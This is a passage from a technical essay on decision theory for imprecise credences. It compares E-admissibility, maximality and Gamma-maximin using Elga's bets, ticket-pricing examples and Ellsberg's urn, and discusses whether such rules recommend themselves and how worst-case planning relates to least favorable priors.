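By the same argument, a precise agent never expects to gain by becoming imprecise, because under its own prior its plan is worth at least as much as anything an imprecise successor could do. An agent with a prior of 0.5 expects $5 from Elga's bets, but it would expect only $2.50 if it turned itself into the coin-tosser or the settled agent that takes only A. An imprecise successor that was sure to take both bets would also get $5, so the agent would be indifferent to that change. Pettigrew and colleagues prove that the precise agent strictly prefers not to change if it gives any positive probability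 to facing a problem in which the successor would pick something the agent considers worse than the best option.

An imprecise agent is therefore permitted to become precise, while a precise agent is permitted to become imprecise only where that makes no difference to what it expects to happen. (There is a related asymmetry when credences are scored for accuracy and not for what they earn.)

A precise agent's stability is not a sign that it has better opinions. An agent with a prior of 0.7 expects $7.50 from taking B alone and $5 from becoming an agent with a prior of 0.5, so it will refuse to change. It would refuse even if its prior of 0.7 came from a misprint, because each precise agent regards its own prior as the best one to act on.

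The asymmetry matters to an agent that gets many opportunities to change. Suppose an imprecise agent reviews its design 100 times, with an independent 1% chance at each review that it picks one of the precise options. The chance that it is precise by the end is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and after that it has no reason of its own to go back. This result depends on the 1% figure, which neither rule supplies. For an agent with a firm habit of staying imprecise, the chance is zero at every review.

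### What "permitted" leaves open

Decision theorists disagree about what it means for an option to survive a rule like E-admissibility. Bradley distinguishes a strong reading, on which the surviving options are all equally good, from a weak one, on which the rule merely gives no reason to reject them. In his example of the weak reading, a vegetarian strikes every meat dish from the menu but may still like some of the remaining dishes much more than others. Bradley thinks that rules for imprecise credences probably support only the weak reading. On that reading, the proof shows only that the rule does not exclude becoming p, not that it recommends doing so.

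*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* offers another reading, borrowed from a theory of vagueness. If an action is permissible according to some probabilities in the set but not others, it is indeterminate whether it is permissible. For an agent facing Elga's bets, it would then be indeterminate whether it may adopt a prior of 0.5, since this is permissible only according to the probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The same goes for 0.3 and 0.7. But according to each probability in the set, the agent may adopt that probability as its prior. On this approach, claims that hold according to every probability are determinately true, so it is determinately true that the agent may become precise, even though it is indeterminate for each prior whether the agent may adopt that one.

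On any of these readings, the rules don't determine how probable the change is. Assuming a random pick among the permitted options doesn't settle it either, because the probability then depends on how the options are counted. If the settled agent's menu is "stay", "become 0.3", "become 0.5" and "become 0.7", a random pick changes it three times out of four. If the menu is "stay" or "become 0.5", it changes half the time, and a menu that lists a thousand priors makes the change almost certain. Augustin and colleagues propose measuring how far an option is E-admissible by the size of the set of probabilities that rank it best. If the agent's set contains only the probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8, taking A alone ranks best over a range of 0.3, and the other two plans over ranges of 0.2 each. These ranges give some indication of how much support each plan has within the agent's opinions, but a wider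 range doesn't make a plan more probable unless the agent picks in proportion to it.

A small fee or reward often won't settle the choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If you are indifferent between two options, any small improvement to one breaks the tie, but if you can't compare them, you may still be unable to after one is slightly improved. Both indifference and incomparability arise here.

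Suppose the settled agent that will accept only A must pay $1 for any change. It may not adopt a prior of 0.3, because it would be paying a dollar to go on doing the same thing. It may still adopt a prior of 0.5, which is worth $4 for certain and is the best option for every probability from 0.44 to 0.6. It may even pay as much as $15 to acquire a prior of 0.7, because at a probability of 0.8 that prior is worth $10 and staying is worth −$5.

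If someone offers the settled agent $1 for adopting a prior of 0.5 and nothing for any other change, it may still decline. It would have to accept only if the reward exceeded $7.50. If the dollar is available for adopting any prior, the agent must take it, since it can adopt 0.3, behave exactly as before and be a dollar richer. The agent that is vague about its own future choices has no equivalent prior to adopt, so under maximality it may decline until the reward exceeds $6.50.

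### Where maximality permits more

Maximality can allow an agent to stay as it is out of habit when E-admissibility forbids it, even if the agent has precise expectations about its own picks. Suppose it accepts A nine times in ten and B three times in ten, which is worth 10.5 − 15p. No probability ranks this best, but no single successor beats it at every p. Taking A alone is worse when p is above 0.45, taking B alone when p is below about 0.51, and taking both when p is below about 0.37. Maximality therefore allows the agent to stay as it is if its only alternatives are single successors. But an agent that picks this way already has a source of chance, which it can also use to choose a successor. If it adopts a prior of 0.3 with probability 60% and a prior of 0.5 with probability 40%, it expects 11 − 15p, which is half a dollar more than staying, whatever p is.

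Both rules allow the agent to adopt a prior of 0.9, which is outside its set, if it expects to face only Elga's bets, because an agent with that prior takes B alone, just as one with a prior of 0.7 does. Neither rule allows this if there is any chance that someone will also offer the successor a ticket for $0.85 that pays $1 if H is true. The successor would buy the ticket, at an expected loss on every probability in the set. Adopting a prior of 0.8 has a higher expected payoff on every probability in the set, because a successor with that prior would make the same choices on Elga's bets and decline the ticket.

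When H is the only thing in doubt, maximality permits nothing that E-admissibility rules out, because the expected value of any plan is linear in p. If the plan that is best at p = 0.9 is worse at p = 0.8 than the plan that is best at 0.8, the gap between their expected values grows as p falls, so the 0.9 plan is worse at every probability in the set.

When a second proposition is involved, maximality can permit an agent to adopt a prior outside its set. Suppose the successor must buy one of three things: a ticket on H for 0.5, a ticket on not-H for 0.5, or a ticket that costs 0.55 and pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads. Every probability in the agent's set gives heads exactly 0.5, so every member values the third ticket at −0.05. A successor convinced that the coin is heavily biased toward heads would buy it, although every member rejects that belief. No member would choose that successor,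 so E-admissibility forbids it. But maximality permits it if each alternative, including staying imprecise, would lead to buying one particular ticket on H or not-H, because each of those tickets is worth less than −0.05 according to some member.

As before, the agent can do better by randomizing. Tossing a coin between a successor with a prior of 0.3 for H and one with a prior of 0.7 is worth 0 under every probability in the set, which beats −0.05. Neither rule therefore permits an agent that can choose its successor this way to adopt the deluded one. If the agent can't randomize, E-admissibility still forbids adopting the deluded successor, but maximality permits it.

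## Do rules for imprecise credences recommend themselves or expected utility?

An agent that knows Elga's two bets are coming can work out what each possible successor would do with them, but an agent redesigning itself for the long run seldom knows which decisions it will face. It can still assign probabilities to those decisions and ask which way of choosing does best on average. If its decision rule then rules out its own way of choosing, it has a reason to change even if it never meets anyone like Elga's bookmaker.

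### Applying a rule to itself

In *Choosing from a point of view*, a lecture based on joint work with Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek, Pettigrew (2025) now allows picking strategies to be random. A strategy picks for a rule if it picks only options that the rule permits, and it picks regularly if it gives every permitted option some chance. The value of a strategy is the expected utility of whatever it picks, averaged over the problems that might arise. The test is to apply the agent's rule to the strategies themselves, as if they were ordinary options.

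- A rule is strongly self-recommending if it permits every strategy that picks for it.
- A rule is weakly self-undermining if it rejects some of the strategies that pick for it.
- A rule is strongly self-undermining if it rejects all of them.

Suppose you had to let someone else choose for you. If your rule is strongly self-undermining, you wouldn't want that person to be someone who uses it. If it is only weakly self-undermining, you would want to know how a person who uses it picks.

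This test is motivated by a weakness in arguments like Elga's, which is that losing a sure gain in one rare situation might be worth it if the rule does well elsewhere. The lecture gives the example of a very risk-averse agent who declines two bets that together guarantee a profit. She thinks it equally likely that she will instead be offered two bets on the same side, so by her own standard, always declining is the best available combination of choices. Pettigrew argued in his 2023 draft that a decision theory's job is to weigh good performance in some situations against bad performance in others, so the fairest way to judge a rule is to use the rule itself to do the weighing.

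*The Ecological Rationality of Decision Criteria* (Galeazzi and Galeazzi 2020) compares rules by a standard other than their own. It simulates many classes of decision problems and finds that maximizing expected utility is generally beneficial, while maximin, which looks only at the worst outcome, always fares badly. A defender of maximin can reply that the simulation measures success by the wrong standard, but someone whose rule fails by its own standard cannot make that reply.

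Passing the test proves little, though, because a rule that permits everything also permits itself. Pettigrew's draft shows that maximin also passes when any problem might come up, since every strategy then has the same worst case, a problem in which all the options yield the lowest possible utility.

### Why expected utility passes

Expected utility theory passes the test for the same reason that each probability ranked itself best. Take an agent with a single probability function p for the state of the world and a probability distribution µ over the problems it may face, and suppose that the two are independent. Write s(D) for the option that strategy s picks in problem D. With finitely many possible problems, the value of s is

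V(s) = Σ µ(D) · E_p(s(D)),

where the sum runs over the problems. (With infinitely many, an integral replaces the sum.) In each problem, E_p(s(D)) can't exceed the expected utility of the best option available, even if s picks at random. A strategy that maximizes expected utility under p reaches that ceiling in every problem, so no strategy has a higher value.

A strategy that falls short of the maximum expected utility in problems with a positive total probability has a strictly lower value. So expected utility theory permits only strategies that are certain, or as good as certain, to maximize expected utility. In the lecture's example, Verity has a credence of 1/3 that a tennis player will win, and doesn't know what price someone will ask for a bet on the player. If she could face any price, she is willing to delegate the decision only to people who maximize expected utility with a credence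 of exactly 1/3.

### A ticket at an unknown price

The same kind of problem shows what goes wrong with careless picking. A ticket pays 1 if H is true, and someone will offer it to the agent at a price t, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with H. An agent that acts on a credence of q buys whenever t is below q. If H has probability p, its expected profit is

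∫₀^q (p − t) dt = pq − q²/2.

This is highest when q = p, and any other q loses (p − q)²/2 by comparison.

Now let the agent's credence in H be the interval [a, b]. E-admissibility and maximality both tell it to buy below a and decline above b, and both permit either choice in between. Suppose it tosses a fair coin whenever it has a choice. It then does the same, on average, as an agent that acts on a half the time and on b the other half, so its expected profit is

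½(pa − a²/2) + ½(pb − b²/2) = p(a + b)/2 − (a² + b²)/4.

An agent that acts on the midpoint, (a + b)/2, expects p(a + b)/2 − (a + b)²/8. Subtracting, the midpoint agent does better by

(a² + b²)/4 − (a + b)²/8 = (b − a)²/8.

The difference does not depend on the probability p, so the coin-tosser would do better by acting on the midpoint, and by the same amount, according to every member of the credal set. For the interval [0.1, 0.8], that amount is 0.49/8, or about 0.061.

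| How the agent chooses | Expected profit if p = 0.1 | If p = 0.45 | If p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.075 |
| Acts on 0.45 | −0.056 | 0.101 | 0.259 |
| Acts on 0.8 | −0.240 | 0.040 | 0.320 |
| Tosses a coin between 0.1 and 0.8 | −0.118 | 0.040 | 0.198 |

At p = 0.45 the agent loses more than half of what it could have earned on the coin. But the loss shrinks with the square of the interval's width, and for a credence of [0.4, 0.5] it is only about 0.001, so a slightly imprecise agent has very little to gain from making itself precise.

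The coin is one example of a general fault. An agent that has an overall chance m of buying and pays c on average, counting zero when it doesn't buy, has an expected profit of pm − c, whether or not it randomizes. The cheapest way to buy with an overall chance of m is to accept every price below m and no others, which costs m²/2 on average. Any agent that doesn't behave this way pays more for the same chance of winning, and would do better, whatever p is, by acting on a credence of m. If the agent buys below a and declines above b, then m lies between a and b, so its rule also permits it to act on m.

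An agent can make this mistake without a coin. It might decline the ticket at 0.3 because one credence function in its set gives H a low probability, and buy it at 0.6 because another gives H a high probability. If the two prices are equally likely, this policy is worth 0.15 less than buying only at 0.3, whatever the probability of H.

### From "nearly all" to "never straightforwardly"

The 2022 blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* contains the earliest version of the claim. It describes an agent with a credence of [0.3, 0.4] that is about to choose between three options whose payoffs are whole numbers up to some maximum. The agent regards every such problem as equally likely, and it picks at random when its rule permits several options. Under each of six rules, including E-admissibility, maximality and Gamma-maximin, the agent would rather act on a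 credence of 0.35 than go on using the rule.

In a 2023 draft, Pettigrew extended this to problems with two options and any payoffs between 0 and 1, all equally likely. He reported that nearly all the proposed rules for imprecise credences undermine themselves, and that only acting on the midpoint recommends itself without exception. For every interval he plotted, acting on the midpoint had higher expected utility than E-admissibility according to each member of the credal set. With three options and a credence of [0.3, 0.6], E-admissibility also had higher expected utility than maximality according to every member. He computed these results for particular distributions, and they hold for intervals on a single proposition, where the midpoint always gives a probability function. Midpoints taken separately for several propositions may not form one, as the case of the three horses showed.

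For E-admissibility and maximality, the draft's results also depended on how the agent picks between permitted options. It assumed that when both options are permitted, the agent takes the one listed first with some fixed probability, whatever the problem. Since the order of listing reveals nothing about the payoffs, this amounts to picking at random. But neither rule requires the agent to pick this way, and an agent that always acts on a credence of 0.45 satisfies both.

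In a May 2025 lecture, Pettigrew called the three main rules only "sometimes weakly self-undermining". In the abstract of the published paper, which appeared online in *Theory and Decision* in October 2025, Pettigrew and colleagues write that popular rules for imprecise probabilities "never straightforwardly undermine themselves", though these rules often require the agent to choose as an expected-utility maximizer would.

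E-admissibility permits only strategies that almost certainly match what some single member of the set would pick. Pettigrew and colleagues also prove the converse, that it permits every such strategy. If the agent treats the problem it faces as unrelated to the state of the world, this restriction on strategies rules out no individual option, because every option that E-admissibility permits in some problem belongs to at least one strategy that it permits. The agent may still buy the ticket at 0.6, for example, provided that it would also buy it at 0.3.

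E-admissibility rejects regular random picking whenever each member of the agent's credal set gives positive probability to problems in which E-admissibility permits an option which that member thinks inferior. So E-admissibility is weakly but not strongly self-undermining.

The result for maximality needs stronger assumptions. All members of the set must share one distribution over the problems, the world and the problem must be independent, and ties for best must have probability zero whichever probability function the agent uses. The uniformly distributed price meets the last condition, because an agent with a given precise credence is indifferent at only one price. Under these assumptions, maximality permits only strategies that make the choices some single probability function would recommend. The proof adapts a theorem that Abraham Wald published in 1947. If no probability function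 ranks a strategy best, some other strategy does better on average in every state of the world, and therefore under every probability function. The earlier argument about the cheapest way of buying is this theorem applied to a single ticket.

### Gamma-maximin does undermine itself

The abstract's "never" doesn't fit what the paper shows about Gamma-maximin. Pettigrew and colleagues return to Ellsberg's urn of 90 marbles, 30 of them red. The agent will face one of two problems, each with probability one half.

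- In one problem it chooses between £10 if the marble is red and a sure £1 plus a further £10 if the marble is blue.
- In the other it chooses between £10 if the marble is blue or yellow and a sure £1 plus a further £10 if the marble is red or yellow.

Gamma-maximin requires the agent to turn down the sure £1 in both problems. The lowest expected values are £3.33 for the bet on red and £1 for its rival in the first problem, and £6.67 and £4.33 in the second. So the rule allows only one strategy, which yields an average of £5 whatever color the marble is. Taking the sure £1 in both problems yields an average of £6 whatever the color. Gamma-maximin therefore rejects the only strategy it allows, which makes it strongly self-undermining in this case.

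Elga's bets can produce the same conflict. In his original story, a Gamma-maximin agent that looks ahead takes both bets and collects $5. Suppose instead that the bookmaker tosses a fair coin and offers only bet A or only bet B. Accepting whichever bet is offered has an expected value of $2.50 at every p, so before the toss the agent would tell a broker to accept. But once a particular bet is offered, its lowest expected value is −$5 or −$7.50, so the agent refuses. Looking ahead can't help, because there is no second bet.

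Gamma-maximin sometimes recommends itself. In the ticket example, a Gamma-maximin agent buys only if the price is below a, the lowest probability in its interval, so it behaves exactly like a precise agent with a credence of a. Its lowest expected profit is a²/2, and no other strategy can guarantee more, since none has an expected profit above a²/2 if H has probability a. The rule fails to recommend itself when the agent might be on either side of a bet.

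Suppose the ticket is equally likely to pay out on H or on not-H, again at a uniformly distributed price, and the agent's credence is [0.1, 0.8]. The agent now buys tickets on H below 0.1 and tickets on not-H below 0.2. Its expected profit is at most 0.083 and may be as low as 0.048. A precise agent with a credence of 0.5 would expect 0.125 whatever the probability of H. The caution that the agent applies to each offer separately costs it money under every member of its set. (Why a credence of 0.5 and no other belongs to the matter of least favorable priors.)

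### If the agent is also unsure which problems will come

The theorem for maximality assumes a single precise distribution over future decision problems. Someone who thinks that thin evidence about H calls for imprecise credences will probably think the same about which decisions the agent will face over the next ten years. A case with two prices shows how much the theorem's result depends on this assumption.

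The ticket on H will cost either 0.3 or 0.6, and r is the probability that it will cost 0.3. The agent's credence in H is [0.1, 0.8], and at either price it tosses a coin to decide whether to buy. If r is exactly ½, buying at 0.3 and declining at 0.6 has an expected value 0.075 higher than tossing the coin, under every probability of H, so maximality forbids tossing the coin.

Now let the agent's credence that the price will be 0.3 run from ¼ to ¾, and let its set include every combination of r and p. To beat the coin under every member, an alternative has to buy more often at 0.3 and less often at 0.6. Any other change loses if p is 0.1 or if p is 0.8. Suppose the alternative raises the chance of buying at 0.3 by d and lowers the chance of buying at 0.6 by e. Its advantage over the coin is

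r · d · (p − 0.3) + (1 − r) · e · (0.6 − p).

For a given r this is linear in p, so it is positive throughout the interval if it is positive at both ends.

- At p = 0.1, the advantage is positive only if e/d is greater than 0.4 · r/(1 − r). When r = ¾, this means greater than 1.2.
- At p = 0.8, it is positive only if e/d is less than 2.5 · r/(1 − r). When r = ¼, this means less than about 0.83.

No e and d satisfy both conditions, so no alternative is better under every member, and maximality permits the coin. By the same calculation, it permits the agent to refuse the ticket at 0.3 and buy it at 0.6, even though that looks foolish. The permission disappears once the agent's credence about the price is strictly between 2/7 and 5/7 (roughly 0.29 and 0.71), because buying only at 0.3 again beats the coin under every member.

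E-admissibility is stricter. If a member gives both prices some chance, tossing the coin could maximize expected utility only if that member's probability for H were both 0.3 and 0.6, which is impossible. The rule therefore forbids the coin unless the range for r extends to certainty. If a member gave probability 1 to the price being 0.3 and probability 0.3 to H, tossing would have as much expected utility as any other option.

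Maximality can also permit several strategies when the agent's expectation about which problem it will face is exact but lopsided. Pettigrew and colleagues note that if the agent gives the first of the two marble problems a probability of 10%, maximality rules out none of the four strategies. The assumption about ties excludes this kind of case, and the result depends on the agent being unable to randomize. If the agent takes the sure £1 in the first problem, and takes it with a probability of 10% in the second, it expects at least £6.49 whatever the urn contains, which is more than the £6.33 that Ellsberg's pattern is worth at these odds. Randomizing makes no such difference in the case of the two prices, because the calculation there already allowed the alternative to randomize.

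So an agent using maximality can defend uncoordinated picking by pointing to its ignorance of the future. The defense weakens as the agent learns. Pettigrew and colleagues find it troubling that evidence about which problems are coming, if good enough to justify precise credences about them, would force the agent to abandon its way of picking. An agent that records the prices it meets will probably narrow its range for r in this way. But the agent is most ignorant when it first considers a redesign for a long and unfamiliar future, and maximality then gives it the least reason to change.

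### Picking like a precise agent without being one

Suppose the agent does coordinate and decides to buy the ticket at any price below 0.45. An observer could not distinguish its purchases from those of an agent with a credence of exactly 0.45. Some would say it has effectively become precise.

Pettigrew and colleagues relate this worry to Levi's distinction between having an exact credence that one can't identify and having no exact credence. E-admissibility requires the agent to pick as if it had an exact credence it couldn't identify, and they suspect that today's defenders of the rule won't like that. But they deny that the agent has such a credence, because it still judges options as an imprecise agent does. Offered the ticket at 0.5, it declines, but unlike an agent with a credence of 0.45, it doesn't think that buying would have been a mistake.

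This difference can affect whom an agent delegates to. Verity would delegate only to people who share her exact credence, whereas a coordinated agent that uses E-admissibility may delegate to anyone who will act consistently on a credence between 0.1 and 0.8.

The agent also needs to coordinate its choices only across the problems it expects to face. If it expects only tickets on H, it needs a single cut-off price and can leave its other opinions as they are. If it expects bets on many propositions and their combinations, at every price, its plan will come close to specifying a complete probability function.

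Pettigrew and colleagues grant that one may doubt the value of "modal coordination", which means coordinating across problems when only one of them will arise. The doubt is fair, because if the price turns out to be 0.6, an agent that buys has followed its rule and is no worse off because it would have declined at 0.3. The doubt is weaker for an agent that meets many such offers, since its average result will tend toward the average calculated in advance. Kellogg Insight's *Pick a Rule, Any Rule* reports a related result by Gossner and Kuzmics, that people who follow consistent rules do better in the long run than people who choose at random.

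Pettigrew goes further in the lecture, arguing that if the usefulness of a credal set is the utility of the acts it leads to, then every imprecise set favors some precise credence over itself. That conclusion doesn't follow for an agent that coordinates. A set of probabilities leads to particular acts only when combined with a way of picking, and a set combined with a cut-off of 0.45 earns exactly as much as a credence of 0.45. Pettigrew also considers the reply that the agent should use its theory to adopt a strategy and then stick to it, an instance of resolute choice. In the imprecise case, he says, this amounts to a form of permissivism, the view that the same evidence can allow several precise credences. The two positions are close, but a permissivist thinks the agent must have one of those credences, while a coordinated agent only uses one to choose acts.

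Pettigrew and colleagues point out that if a rule's value in each state of the world were that of the best option it permits, the best rule would be the one that permits everything. This is a problem for anyone who tries to escape the results by valuing rules in this way, so that a rule loses no value when an agent carelessly picks a worse option it permits.

### Can a rule that rejects itself be correct?

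Pettigrew thinks that no self-undermining rule can be the true account of rational choice. If such a rule were correct, whatever it forbids would be irrational. But it forbids choosing in accordance with itself, so it would be irrational to follow the correct theory of rationality, which seems absurd. David Lewis made a similar point about a consumer magazine that rates a rival magazine as a best buy and itself as unacceptable.

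Following a correct theory can be unwise, for example because it takes too long to apply or because the agent is bound to misapply it. The argument excludes such cases by assuming that using the rule takes no time or effort and that the agent always applies it correctly. It also excludes cases like Newcomb's problem.

This argument threatens Gamma-maximin, which can reject every strategy for using it. The argument has much less force against E-admissibility and maximality, which reject some strategies for using them and accept others. These two rules leave open how to pick among the options they permit, but applying either rule to strategies gives some guidance.

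A defender of Gamma-maximin can still resist. The rule forbids a certain strategy before the agent knows which problem it will face and requires the corresponding act afterward. These are different options assessed with different information, so the rule never requires and forbids the same thing at the same time. A contradiction follows only if whatever is rational to do at the time must also be rational to plan. Many people find that obvious, but the defender already gives up something close to it by letting later choices depart from earlier plans.

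Pettigrew and colleagues discuss another way to remove the conflict for risk-sensitive theories. The agent could change its credences when it learns which problem it faces, even though learning this gives it no evidence about the world. They call that a significant bullet to bite, and it seems no easier to accept for an agent that refused to become precise because its evidence didn't justify precise credences.

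Whether a rule is incorrect because it undermines itself matters less to an agent that can rewrite itself. Before the coin decides which of Elga's bets to offer, the Gamma-maximin agent can see that it will refuse the bet and earn nothing if it stays as it is. A successor that accepts either bet has an expected gain of $2.50 under every probability in the agent's set. If changing costs less than $2.50, the agent's own rule requires it to arrange for the bet to be accepted, whatever it thinks about the correct theory of rational choice.

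## Does worst-case planning amount to adopting one prior?

A Gamma-maximin agent that expects one of Elga's bets has reason to commit to its answer in advance. If it can commit to all its choices in advance, it applies its rule once, to whole plans, rather than to each choice as it arrives. Under fairly mild conditions, the plan it chooses will also be a best plan for some precise agent whose prior belongs to the credal set. Planning for the worst case is still not the same as having a single prior, because the matching prior changes with the decisions the agent expects to face and does not always determine the plan.

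### A game against nature

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) treats worst-case planning as a game between the agent and nature. The agent picks a plan, possibly at random, and nature picks a probability function from the credal set. Neither sees the other's move, and nature gains whatever the agent loses. V(s, p) is the expected utility of plan s under the probability function p.

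If the agent had to move first, nature would answer each plan with the p that makes it worth least, so the agent would pick a Gamma-maximin plan. If nature had to move first, the agent would answer each p with its best plan, so nature would pick a least favorable prior, the p under which the best achievable expected utility is lowest. Moving second is never a disadvantage, and therefore

max over s of min over p of V(s, p) ≤ min over p of max over s of V(s, p).

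The minimax theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann in 1928, gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. In the version that Grünwald and Dawid use, there are finitely many states of the world and the payoffs are bounded. The credal set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed, meaning it contains its own boundary. If the agent also randomizes over a finite list of plans, some plan s* and prior p* achieve the common value, v.

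1. Since s* is a Gamma-maximin plan, V(s*, p) is at least v for every p in the set, including p*.
2. Since p* is a least favorable prior, V(s, p*) is at most v for every plan s, including s*.
3. So V(s*, p*) is exactly v, and no plan is worth more than v under p*. The agent's worst-case plan is a best plan for a precise agent with the prior p*.

s* and p* form a saddle point, which means neither the agent nor nature could do better by changing only its own move.

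When H is the only thing in doubt, a graph shows why the best worst-case guarantee equals the best expected utility under the least favorable prior. Each plan's expected utility, plotted against the probability of H, is a straight line. The highest line at each probability shows the best the agent could do there, and these highest points form a curve that is straight or bends upward. The least favorable prior is the probability in the credal interval where this curve is lowest. If the lowest point is inside the interval, either one of the lines through it is level, or one slopes up and another slopes down, and mixing those two plans in the right proportion gives a level line. If the lowest point is at an end of the interval, some line through it stays level or rises toward the other end. In every case, some plan guarantees the height of the lowest point. No plan can guarantee more, because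 none has a higher expected utility at that probability.

*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes that even the finite version of the theorem fails without randomization. In the six-option coin example from Troffaes, Gamma-maximin selects a sure 2.35, which isn't optimal for any prior in the set. If the agent can randomize, it selects the 20–80 mixture worth 2.4, which is optimal for the least favorable prior, a 0.4 probability of heads. For problems with infinitely many states, *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) gives similar conditions: randomized decision rules and a convex set of priors that is compact in a suitable sense.

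### The prior depends on the offers

The ticket that pays 1 if H is true, at a price t equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, shows what kind of prior this is. The agent's credence in H is [0.1, 0.8], as before. If it will only be able to buy, the best it can do at a probability of p is to buy below p, which is worth p²/2. That is lowest at 0.1. If someone will only ask it to sell, so that it receives t and pays 1 if H is true, the best it can do is to sell above p, which is worth

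∫ₚ¹ (t − p) dt = (1 − p)²/2.

This is lowest at 0.8. If offers to buy and offers to sell are equally likely, the best achievable profit is the average of the two, which is lowest at 0.5.

| Offers the agent expects | Best achievable profit if H has probability p | Least favorable prior | Profit the plan guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to buy | p²/2 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Only to sell | (1 − p)²/2 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
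| Either, with equal chance | (p² + (1 − p)²)/4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

More generally, if a share w of the offers are offers to buy, the least favorable prior is 1 − w, or the nearest end of the interval if 1 − w falls outside it. The agent's opinion about rain shouldn't move from 0.1 to 0.8 because a bookmaker has stopped selling tickets and started buying them, since its evidence about H is the same throughout. A least favorable prior therefore can't be an ordinary opinion about H. It summarizes what to guard against, given the agent's opinions and the decisions ahead.

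The name "least favorable prior" also makes the prior sound gloomier than it is. An agent that expects only to buy plans as if the ticket were probably worthless. But if it may be on either side of the trade, neither answer about H is bad news in itself, and the least favorable prior is an even 0.5. Grünwald and Dawid show that a least favorable prior is in general the one with the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that depends on the decision problem. If a forecaster loses the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, this is the ordinary entropy of information theory. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern 2011) cites this result in reply to the complaint that worst-case rules are too pessimistic.

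The last row restates the earlier case of tickets on H and on not-H, since selling a ticket on H is equivalent to buying one on not-H. An agent that applies Gamma-maximin to each offer separately buys below 0.1 and sells above 0.8. Under every probability in its set, it does worse than an agent that plans in advance, and its worst-case expected gain is only 0.0475. The agent that plans in advance has the same credal set and decision rule, and does better only because it applies the rule earlier.

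This difference also appears in financial markets, where an investor who averts ambiguity in this way may see a price and neither buy nor sell over a wide range, here from 0.1 to 0.8, which no precise agent would do. But many investors place limit orders, which are instructions given in advance to trade only at a stated price or better. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) shows that in markets that work this way, all of such an investor's behavior is consistent with maximizing expected utility. *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion from Wald's 1947 theorem, which also underlies the result for maximality. Neither result implies that the same prior will explain the investor's behavior when the available trades change, and in the table three different priors explain one agent's behavior.

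### When the agent is unsure about the offers too

The requirement of convexity starts to matter when an agent has imprecise credences about which offers will come. Suppose its credence that the offer will be to buy runs from ¼ to ¾, and its set of probability functions includes every combination of a value in that range with a probability for H. Each member of the set treats the direction of the trade as independent of H, but an average of two members generally does not.

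One member of the set gives probability ¾ to the offer being to buy and 0.1 to H, and another gives these ¼ and 0.8. If the two are averaged equally, H has a probability of 0.275 if the offer is to buy and 0.625 if the offer is to sell, so being asked to buy a ticket has become evidence that the ticket is bad.

Adding such averages doesn't change the Gamma-maximin plan, because a plan's expected utility under an average of priors lies between its expected utilities under those priors. But the prior that supports the plan may be one of the added averages, as it is here. The best plan buys below about 0.29 and sells above about 0.64, and it guarantees about 0.054. An agent using a single cut-off price for both kinds of offer could guarantee at most about 0.039. The plan suits a precise agent who suspects that people tend to sell tickets when H is false and buy them when it is true. No prior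 in the original set reflects that suspicion, and the imprecise agent has no evidence for it. The imprecise agent leaves a gap between its buying and selling prices because it knows little about either question.

So "adopting one of its own priors" can be inaccurate even as a description of the plan. The agent plans as if it had a single precise prior, but that prior may not be in its set.

### A prior that leaves the plan open

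Suppose the agent must guess whether H is true and wins 1 if it is right. If it guesses H with probability x, its chance of winning is xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), where p is the probability of H. As p ranges over [0.1, 0.8], the lowest chance of winning is the smaller of 0.9 − 0.8x and 0.2 + 0.6x, which is highest when x is ½. Tossing a fair coin therefore guarantees a 0.5 chance of winning, while guessing H outright guarantees 0.1 and guessing not-H outright guarantees 0.2.

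The least favorable prior is 0.5, but an agent with a credence of 0.5 in H values every way of guessing equally. It may toss a coin, but it may also guess H every time, which the imprecise agent regards as nearly the worst thing it could do. No other prior makes the coin toss optimal, because an agent with a credence above 0.5 always guesses H and one with a credence below 0.5 always guesses not-H. Grünwald and Dawid discuss the same game with every probability allowed, and conclude that knowing the least favorable prior is "of no help whatsoever" in finding the worst-case plan.

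They contrast it with a forecasting game in which the agent states a probability q for H and loses 2(1 − q)² if H is true and 2q² if it is false, a penalty known as the Brier score. The least favorable prior is again 0.5, but an agent with a credence of 0.5 now has only one best forecast, 0.5, so the prior settles the plan. That forecast loses 0.5 whatever the probability of H. The prior also settles the plan for the ticket at a random price, because an agent with a credence of 0.5 strictly prefers one answer at every price except 0.5.

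Grünwald and Dawid prove that if the game has a saddle point and only one least favorable prior, any best plan for that prior is also optimal in the worst case, provided that plans that tie under one prior in the set tie under all of them. The two ways of guessing fail this last condition, since they tie when H has a probability of 0.5 but are worth 0.8 and 0.2 when it has a probability of 0.8.

Harmful ties will often arise, because the worst-case prior is the one at which the best available plan has the lowest expected value, and two plans are frequently equally good there. With finitely many plans, the graph of the best achievable value against the prior consists of straight pieces. If its lowest point lies inside the interval, that point is either a corner, where different plans tie, or part of a level stretch. Troffaes's coin example has a corner at 0.4. A precise agent with that prior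 could choose the option that pays 4 on tails. By the imprecise agent's credences, that option could be worth as little as 1.2, whereas the mixture guarantees 2.4.

In Elga's original pair of bets, every prior from 0.4 to 0.6 is least favorable. Strictly inside that range, taking both bets is the only best plan, so a successor with such a prior needs no further instructions. A successor with a prior of exactly 0.4 might take bet A alone. In the marble problems where Gamma-maximin rejects itself, any prior that gives blue a probability between 7/30 and 13/30 is least favorable, and strictly inside that range the only best plan is to take the sure £1 in both problems.

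### Planning in advance and deciding after the evidence

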